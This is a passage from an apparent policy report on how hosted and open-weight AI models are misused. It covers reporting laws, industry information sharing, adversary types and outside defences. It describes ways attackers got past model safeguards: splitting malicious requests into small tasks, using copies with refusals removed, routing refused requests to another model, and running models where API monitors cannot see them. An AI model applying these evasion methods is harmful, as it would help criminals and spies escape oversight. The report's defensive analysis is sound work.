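| New York's RAISE Act | It causes catastrophic harm | A state office for AI oversight | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that it happened |
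| China's rules for generative AI services | The provider finds unlawful content or misuse by a user | The relevant authorities | Promptly |

California and New York require the company to tell an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

None of these duties requires the company to tell the public. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, though from 2027 the state must publish an annual summary without names. The summary might show a researcher that three incidents occurred, but not who caused them or which model was used.

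Developers that release open weights still have the main duties. The EU excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not when their models are in the most capable class. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they publish the weights. It does not require a developer below that threshold to report, even if criminals use its model.

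Few of the cases in the companies' threat reports would meet California's threshold. GTG-20006 spied on ministries and embassies, and the dating apps deceived at least 25,000 people, but Anthropic described no mass casualties or billion-dollar losses from either. Without voluntary threat reports, Anthropic would probably have told the public nothing about these cases.

### The same attack through a hosted model and downloaded weights

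Suppose a gang uses a US company's model to write ransomware that shuts down a French hospital's computers. One patient dies because an ambulance is diverted to another hospital, and the attack costs $40 million. The company offers its models in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice.

If the gang used the hosted model, the company might find the prompts in its logs two weeks later. Because the death makes this a serious incident, the code would give the company ten days to report it after learning that its model was involved. The company could explain what the gang asked for, how the model replied and when the account was closed.

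If the gang had downloaded the weights, the company would have the same duty but might not know it had anything to report. Police might seize the gang's server eight months later, find the model and tell the company, or they might never find it. Even if they did tell the company, it could describe the harm to the hospital but would know little about the gang's prompts and have no account to close.

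To narrow this gap, the code requires companies that sign it to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and downstream developers a clear way to report them. This should help when a security firm publishes an analysis of the ransomware and names the model, but it won't help if the only trace of the model is on the gang's computer.

California would not require a report in either version, because one death and $40 million fall far below its threshold. It would require one for the same death if the gang had stolen a closed model's weights, because any death caused by a breach of the weights is enough. Downloading published weights does not count as a breach.

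Suppose AI agents working with almost no human direction attacked 30 hospitals and 60 patients died. The company would have 15 days after discovering this to report it to California. It would have 72 hours under the New York law, which is due to take effect in January 2027. Both periods depend on what the company knows, so they might never start if the agents ran on a private copy of the model.

### China's rules for services and for open weights

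China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* require a provider that finds unlawful content to remove it, adjust the model where necessary, and report both the incident and any misuse by a user. They set no minimum level of death or damage for reporting. If the ransomware gang had used a service offered to the public in China, the provider would have had to report the gang as soon as it discovered the misuse, even if no hospital had been harmed.

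DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish no threat reports, but all three run hosted services in China and may be sending the authorities many reports that the public never sees. Those reports could cover very different people from the ones in OpenAI's and Anthropic's case studies. Chinese law treats some political speech as unlawful, so a provider might have to report a dissident as well as a fraudster.

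The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. China's rules for generative AI apply to services, so they would cover a company that hosts a model's weights for the Chinese public, but not someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home.

Some guidance also covers disclosure. China's AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026, and the national standards committee TC260 has addressed open-weight models directly. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 advises that open-source developers and communities should work together on who discloses risks and who has which security obligations. The focus on disclosing risks is sensible because a developer can warn people about a dangerous flaw in its model without knowing who has exploited it.

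The advice is not legally binding, but Chinese regulators use recommended standards when they judge whether a company has obeyed binding rules, so a company that ignores one takes some risk. That gives regulators much more influence over Alibaba's hosted service than over a volunteer who publishes a modified copy of Qwen.

### Private sharing between companies

Companies also exchange information with each other. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and aims to prevent harm, while an incident report formally notifies a government body of an event that qualifies under its rules.

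The AI industry's main channel for sharing information about threats is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in late 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, it announced an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Information Sharing* lists possible threat actors, methods of attack and technical indicators as examples of what could be shared. If OpenAI banned a group trying to make a nerve agent, for instance, it could warn Anthropic before the group opened a Claude account.

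In February 2026, the forum reported that members had successfully shared these kinds of information. It did not disclose which companies took part, how often they shared or whether a warning had stopped anyone, so outsiders have no evidence to judge whether the arrangement works well.

The forum's scope and membership also limit what it can do about open weights. It focuses on national security and public safety, so ordinary fraud is largely outside its scope. Its members Google, Meta and OpenAI publish weights, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral weren't members. Neither was Hugging Face, which could see LAMEHUG's requests to Qwen. The companies most likely to notice misuse of an open-weight model may therefore have no way to report it through the forum.

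Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that useful information has to reach the right people across the wider AI ecosystem in time. Sharing it directly with model hosts and Chinese developers would be an obvious next step, but an awkward one, because Anthropic and OpenAI accuse some of the Chinese developers of stealing from them.

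### What to publish and what to keep private

Confidential sharing is best for information that loses its value when criminals see it, such as the address of a server that a gang is still using. If Anthropic gives the address to Google privately, Google can search its own records for the gang without prompting it to switch servers.

The same reasoning applies to ways around a model's safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A company that learns of a new method can warn its competitors, let everyone fix their hosted models, and then publish the method.

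An open-weight developer can't fix every copy of its model, because each person who runs one decides whether to install an update. That is a weak reason to keep a way around the model's safeguards secret permanently, because a determined attacker can already strip out the safeguards and would gain very little from the disclosure. A school that runs the model for its pupils would gain much more, since it could add a filter.

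Public reports also reach those outside private groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, including small hospitals and most researchers, journalists and developers of modified models. They can't prepare for a kind of attack they've never heard of. Publication also lets outsiders challenge a company's conclusions, which is especially important when the company accuses a competitor.

Adversaries learn something from almost any report, but they learn little from account totals and detection times. The bigger danger is teaching other criminals which signals exposed the banned users. A company could share those signals only with other companies and the authorities.

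Most of the secrecy in the new laws is easier to defend for a few months than permanently. A regulator that receives a report about an active attack has good reason to keep it private while police investigate. Once the investigation is over and developers have fixed what they can, the regulator could publish the type of actor, the harm and whether the model was hosted or downloaded, without naming the victim.

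## What the evidence means for guarding against different adversaries

A filter that stops a curious teenager may barely slow a spy agency, so open release matters more for some adversaries than for others. The published cases are too selective to show how common each kind of adversary is, but they give some idea of how each kind responds when a company tries to stop them.

### Five kinds of adversary

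Novices are the hardest adversaries to find in threat reports, because someone who asks a hosted model for help making a poison, gets a refusal and gives up won't become a case study. Refusals and filters probably work best on novices because they don't know which harmless-looking questions to ask instead, though more capable users often do. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small web-development tasks.

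When a model's weights are open, a novice can download a copy from which someone else has already removed the refusals. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That is too strong for people who only use the ordinary version, but about right for anyone who looks for a modified one. Two obstacles remain: the absence of any dangerous knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data and, for biological or chemical weapons, the difficulty of the laboratory work.

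Lone attackers are much easier to find. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's September report targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included users' political opinions from one political campaign platform. Lawfare describes another hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

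A ban should set back someone working alone more than a gang with staff to open new accounts, but often not for long. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The hacktivist worked for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed the requests with the customers' own. An identity check can't catch this, because the real customer has already passed it. Customers can help by keeping keys out of public code and watching for unexpected charges. An attacker with open weights doesn't need a key, so the remaining safeguards are the victims' own defences and the records of any company that hosts the model.

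Organised criminals accept bans as a normal part of business. One Cambodian scam operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report had separate departments for finding victims, greeting them and supervising staff. It used ChatGPT to write daily reports that included the scammers' estimate of how much they could take from each victim. Sharing indicators is especially useful against a group like this because the group depends on many companies. It found Indonesian men through social media advertisements, moved them to Telegram and collected bank transfers. The advertising platform, Telegram and the banks could each have interrupted the scam, whichever model wrote the messages.

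Expert teams can do much of the work themselves, so a refusal may only delay them. Anthropic found a weapons cell in Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation tools that worked offline. Controls on rocket parts would still apply to this cell even if it switched to an open-weight model.

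States can pay for their own systems or hijack someone else's. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a platform that lets the intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so the ban ended the consultant's design work with Claude but did not stop the surveillance. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that UNC6508, a suspected Chinese espionage group, put an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. SiliconANGLE notes that this kept the group's prompts out of view of the companies that monitor commercial APIs.

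| Adversary | Behaviour in the published cases | Most useful safeguards on a hosted model | What remains with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Rarely visible, perhaps because many give up after a refusal | Refusals and filters | Missing knowledge in the model; the difficulty of physical work |
| Lone criminals and hacktivists | Attack dozens of targets; replace or steal accounts | Bans, identity checks and alerts about stolen keys | Records at hosting companies; victims' defences |
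| Organised crime | Spreads work over many staff, accounts and companies | Shared indicators and bans on whole networks | Action by advertising platforms, messaging services, banks and police |
| Expert teams | Hide the purpose of their work and split it up | Vetted access; investigation across many sessions | Controls on materials and equipment |
| States | Use hosted and local models together | Detection that lets the developer warn victims and governments | Victims' defences; intelligence work |

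The benefit of hosting a model depends on which adversary in this table the developer faces. A developer that hosts its model can stop many novices outright. It probably won't stop a determined state, but it can see what the state is attempting, as when Anthropic learned which Ukrainian drone companies Russian spies were targeting. With open release, the public therefore loses some protection against weak adversaries and some warning about strong ones.

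### Does sophistication still show who is attacking?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that investigators can no longer rely on an operation's sophistication to tell who is behind it, a claim that affects every profile based on skill. The hacktivist, a criminal group and the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had all built custom tools and used AI agents against many victims. Anthropic thinks the main remaining difference between such actors is what they want.

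One of its cases shows how misleading a label for an attacker's skill can be. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, targeted about 50 organisations and set AI agents to look for unknown flaws in security products. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and Amazon's safety policy gives someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of cyber operations as its example of a moderately skilled attacker. But one of the two had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so that student may have been well above the average undergraduate before using Claude.

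That uncertainty applies to all of the cases. Nobody measured what the attackers could do without AI, and Anthropic chose the most notable operations, which would tend to favour unusually able people. Its study of 832 banned accounts offers some broader support, since the number of techniques was almost the same for skilled and unskilled users, though Claude judged their skill.

Anthropic's own report also contains evidence against the strongest version of the claim. GTG-20006 broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, and it suppressed WhatsApp read receipts so victims wouldn't notice someone else reading their messages. By contrast, one member of the criminal group exposed their server's address and the access tokens for several of their Telegram bots. The two may have had similar tools, but an investigator could still have learned a lot from how carefully each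 used them.

State attackers are also more patient than criminals. Ticong reports that UNC6508 kept its access to some research networks for more than a year. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, the computer scientist Craig Costello argues that well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, targeted operations even as AI makes ordinary crime easier. Google's analysts found that publicly available attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). So Anthropic is probably right that custom tools and a long list of victims no longer suggest a state attacker, but staying hidden for a year still does, at least for now.

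The claim is also about hacking, and there is little evidence that it extends to biology. The people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, some with access to high-containment laboratories, so these cases don't show an amateur reaching the same level.

OpenAI's earlier findings mostly agree with Anthropic's about the methods threat actors use. Nimmo and colleagues reported in October 2025 that threat actors were adding AI to their existing routines, and found no evidence that OpenAI's models had given them new tactics or offensive capabilities. Anthropic also says that its hacking cases involved familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and phishing, but adds that speeding up an old method can change who is able to use it. If a campaign once needed ten people for a month and AI now does nine-tenths of the work, one person can run it in the same time.

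The findings also come from different periods, and this subject changes quickly. In early September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen criminals or spies use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets (Help Net Security, *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, 2026). Ten weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system called exploit_agent that found flaws, wrote attacks and launched them without human involvement.

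For developers, this makes "moderately skilled" an ambiguous description of a hacker. It could mean what someone can do before they get the model or what they can do with it. A test of uplift needs the first meaning, so the evaluator has to recruit people by their unaided ability. A profile should also cover how long the attackers will persist, what access they already have and how much they mind being noticed. Zhang's six attributes include time and existing access but leave out motive, which Anthropic considers the most important difference.

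### How skilled and unskilled actors combine

A profile of one person or group can also leave out how adversaries help each other. If a specialist spends 40 hours removing an open-weight model's refusals and 2,000 people download the result, the work comes to 72 seconds per user. None of those users needs to know how the refusals were removed, and the specialist may never learn what they did with the model.

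The same thing happens with the software built around models. Several groups in Anthropic's report used PentAGI or software derived from it. PentAGI is a public framework in which AI agents test computer systems for weaknesses. In November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about another such framework, ARTEX, because attackers had used it against banks, hospitals and government bodies.

Closed models don't prevent this kind of cooperation. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that criminals already sell access to public models whose safeguards they have bypassed, passing them off as purpose-built hacking tools. But a developer can repair a hosted model and shut down the seller's accounts, which also cuts off the buyers, whereas it can't repair 2,000 downloaded copies or cut off their users.

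A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore consider at least two adversaries together, one who modifies the model and one who uses it. OpenAI partly did this in its gpt-oss tests, which combined a $1 million training budget with a threshold about novices. But a specialist can pass on weights, software and written instructions much more easily than good judgment, a laboratory or steady hands.

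However, Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that most of the risk from them comes from well-resourced actors. Google likewise regards the price of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers for threat actors.

The cost of running a large open-weight model limits how much people use it more than whether they can use it at all. A novice with 20 questions can rent one for very little, but someone who wants 100 agents to attack websites around the clock for a month would pay much more. Cost therefore matters most for attacks that need constant work, and the spread of modified copies matters most where a few answers would be enough to cause harm.

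Thieves can avoid even that cost by using AI through other people's accounts. Google's Mandiant unit investigated attackers who broke into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. The security company Symantec set up a fake unprotected AI service and recorded more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, testing stolen keys, or searching for exposed configuration files. One attacker sent the decoy its full instructions for finding targets, stealing passwords and installing software to mine cryptocurrency.

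That attacker would have used someone else's computers, and a developer would have had no account to ban. But Symantec got a copy of the attacker's plans, which wouldn't have happened if the attacker had paid for its own hardware. Poorer adversaries may be able to obtain a large model, but they usually have to run it where someone else could be watching.

### Whether banned users move to open-weight models

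There is weaker evidence for displacement, where users banned by Anthropic or OpenAI switch to a downloaded model, than for threat actors using several models. If every banned user switched, bans would achieve little except to make misuse harder to see.

Nimmo and colleagues gave several examples in October 2025 of threat actors using more than one AI model. A probable Russian influence operation asked ChatGPT for prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models. A Chinese-language phishing group used ChatGPT to research what it could automate with DeepSeek, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that it went ahead. OpenAI also recognised an influence operation exposed by Anthropic as the work of an actor it had disrupted the year before. In the Chinese police case from February 2026, a user whom ChatGPT had refused also said that colleagues were trying local models.

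People have ordinary reasons to use more than one model, so these examples don't establish that bans displaced anyone to another model. The studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude for conversations and another company's model for pictures because Claude doesn't make pictures. A Chinese military researcher who built targeting software with Claude ran a private model alongside it and connected the two.

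Anthropic's September 2026 report contains better evidence. In May, the company's classifiers blocked requests connected with an attempt to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible. The requests came through a service for life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. The service's developers had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and they later added a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic banned the operator, but the operator regained access to Claude within days and kept using it for other work.

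Anthropic says Z.ai's researchers also switched models. They stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic found a political propaganda operation on Claude in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban.

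These cases show that users respond to safeguards by looking for weaker ones, but none is a documented case of a banned user moving to an open-weight model. Anthropic doesn't say whether the life scientists' fallback model had open weights, and Z.ai's second choice was a closed model. UNC6508 did run an open-weight model, but no public evidence shows that anyone had banned the group first.

Many banned users seem to prefer regaining access to closed models over switching to open-weight ones. Google found people pooling accounts and automatically registering new ones, which they probably wouldn't do if a free open-weight model served them as well. That preference could weaken as open-weight models catch up, so evidence from 2026 may soon be out of date.

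Pushing adversaries towards weaker models can also be worthwhile. Anthropic's classifiers blocked a researcher outside the US from getting help with bird flu experiments on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic thinks these models gave much less help than its best ones would have. Someone who moved to a weaker open-weight model would similarly get less help, but the developer would no longer be able to see what they were doing.

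Researchers would need to follow people between companies to measure displacement. A closed developer could give a trusted third party scrambled versions of the phone numbers and payment details of 1,000 banned users and 1,000 similar users it hadn't banned. The third party could then check how many people in each group opened accounts within the next month with companies that host open-weight models. If 200 of the banned users and 20 of the others did, the difference of 180 would be a reasonable estimate of displacement to those hosts. It would be a minimum, because it would miss anyone who used a new identity or ran a model at home. Police could also record which models they find on seized computers and whether the owner had previously lost a hosted account.

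Surveys of exposed servers can show some demand for permissive models, but not what the people running those models used before. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story about a scan of servers running open-weight models, reports that researchers could read the standing instructions for about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm.

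### One attack by two routes

Suppose two criminals want to steal patient records from a chain of dental clinics and demand money for them. They use AI agents to write convincing emails, get into the network and find the records. They could use a hosted closed model, or download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

| Stage | Hosted closed model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
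| Getting the model | The developer can check identity and payment | A repository can require a login, but other copies exist |
| Preparing emails and software | The model can refuse; the developer can ban the account | Nobody outside the pair can see the work |
| Reaching the clinics | Email filters, updated software and alert staff can stop the attack | The same |
| Working inside the network | The clinics' security software can notice, and so can the developer | Only the clinics can notice |
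| Collecting the money | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and police can intervene | The same |
| Afterwards | The developer's records can help police and other victims | Evidence remains only on the victims' and criminals' computers |

The fourth stage has become more important as criminals use agents. An agent usually sends the results of each step back to the model, which chooses the next one. If the model is hosted, the developer receives a record of the break-in as it happens, possibly including the names of the clinics, and could warn them during the theft.

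When an attacker uses a hosted model, the developer has three chances to stop the attack before the money changes hands, and other people have three more. If each chance independently stops 20% of the attacks that reach it, about 26% of attacks succeed (0.8⁶). Without the developer's three chances, about 51% succeed (0.8³), and the other three would each have to stop 36% to bring the success rate back to 26%.

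These numbers are invented, and real defences aren't independent, since a careful criminal is likely to beat several of them. But the example shows why it is a mistake to assume either that open release removes every defence or that the remaining ones will make up for those lost.

The pair might also rent the open-weight model from a hosting company. That company would have the same three chances as a closed developer if it checked its customers and looked for misuse.

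### Defences outside the model

The clinics' defences don't depend on where the criminals got their model. Installing security updates promptly is probably the most urgent of them, because attackers can now use AI to work out what an update fixed and attack sites that haven't installed it. The exploit_agent system does this by comparing a web application's code before and after the update. It was connected to both leading hosted models and local ones, so neither kind of developer could have shut it down alone.

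An organisation that installs updates once a month leaves a newly announced flaw open for about 15 days on average. If an attack is ready within hours, the organisation is exposed for nearly all of that time. Installing urgent updates automatically within a day would remove most of the exposure, but could break other software. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says attackers mostly go after known flaws that nobody has fixed, and argues that defenders will need AI agents too. Google sells security services and would benefit if people took this advice, but faster patching doesn't require buying anything from Google.

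Patching can't stop zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that have no patch. Google counted 22 of them in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The clinics would do better to limit how much one compromised account can reach and to keep backups that an intruder can't alter. The French-speaking hacktivist poisoned one victim's backups, presumably so that restoring them would let the attacker back in.

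Email filters also work against attackers using either kind of model if they check the sender, links and attachments. Filters and staff training that rely on spotting clumsy language will catch less, because any decent model writes fluent Spanish or Japanese. Even a good filter checks only email messages. GTG-20006 abused a legitimate way of signing in to cloud email, which an organisation may need to restrict separately, and the Cambodian scammers found their victims through advertisements.

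Screening DNA orders is an important outside defence against biological weapons. Many companies that make DNA check whether an ordered sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. These checks could stop a novice who got excellent instructions from an uncensored model but still had to buy the DNA.

Screening DNA orders would do much less to stop some of the people in Anthropic's biological cases. The bird flu researcher's group probably already had samples of the virus, and a state laboratory may be able to make its own DNA. Another researcher used Claude to redesign toxins, which may not closely resemble anything on a screening list. Inspections, laboratory security and oversight by research funders are more relevant to these people, though a government that supports the work has little reason to apply them.

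Developers should therefore consider outside defences when deciding whether to publish weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend. If a model mainly helps people write phishing emails, those emails would face filters that organisations have used for years. Defences would be much weaker against a model that is unusually good at designing toxins that screening would miss, so its developer would have a stronger reason to keep it on a hosted service.
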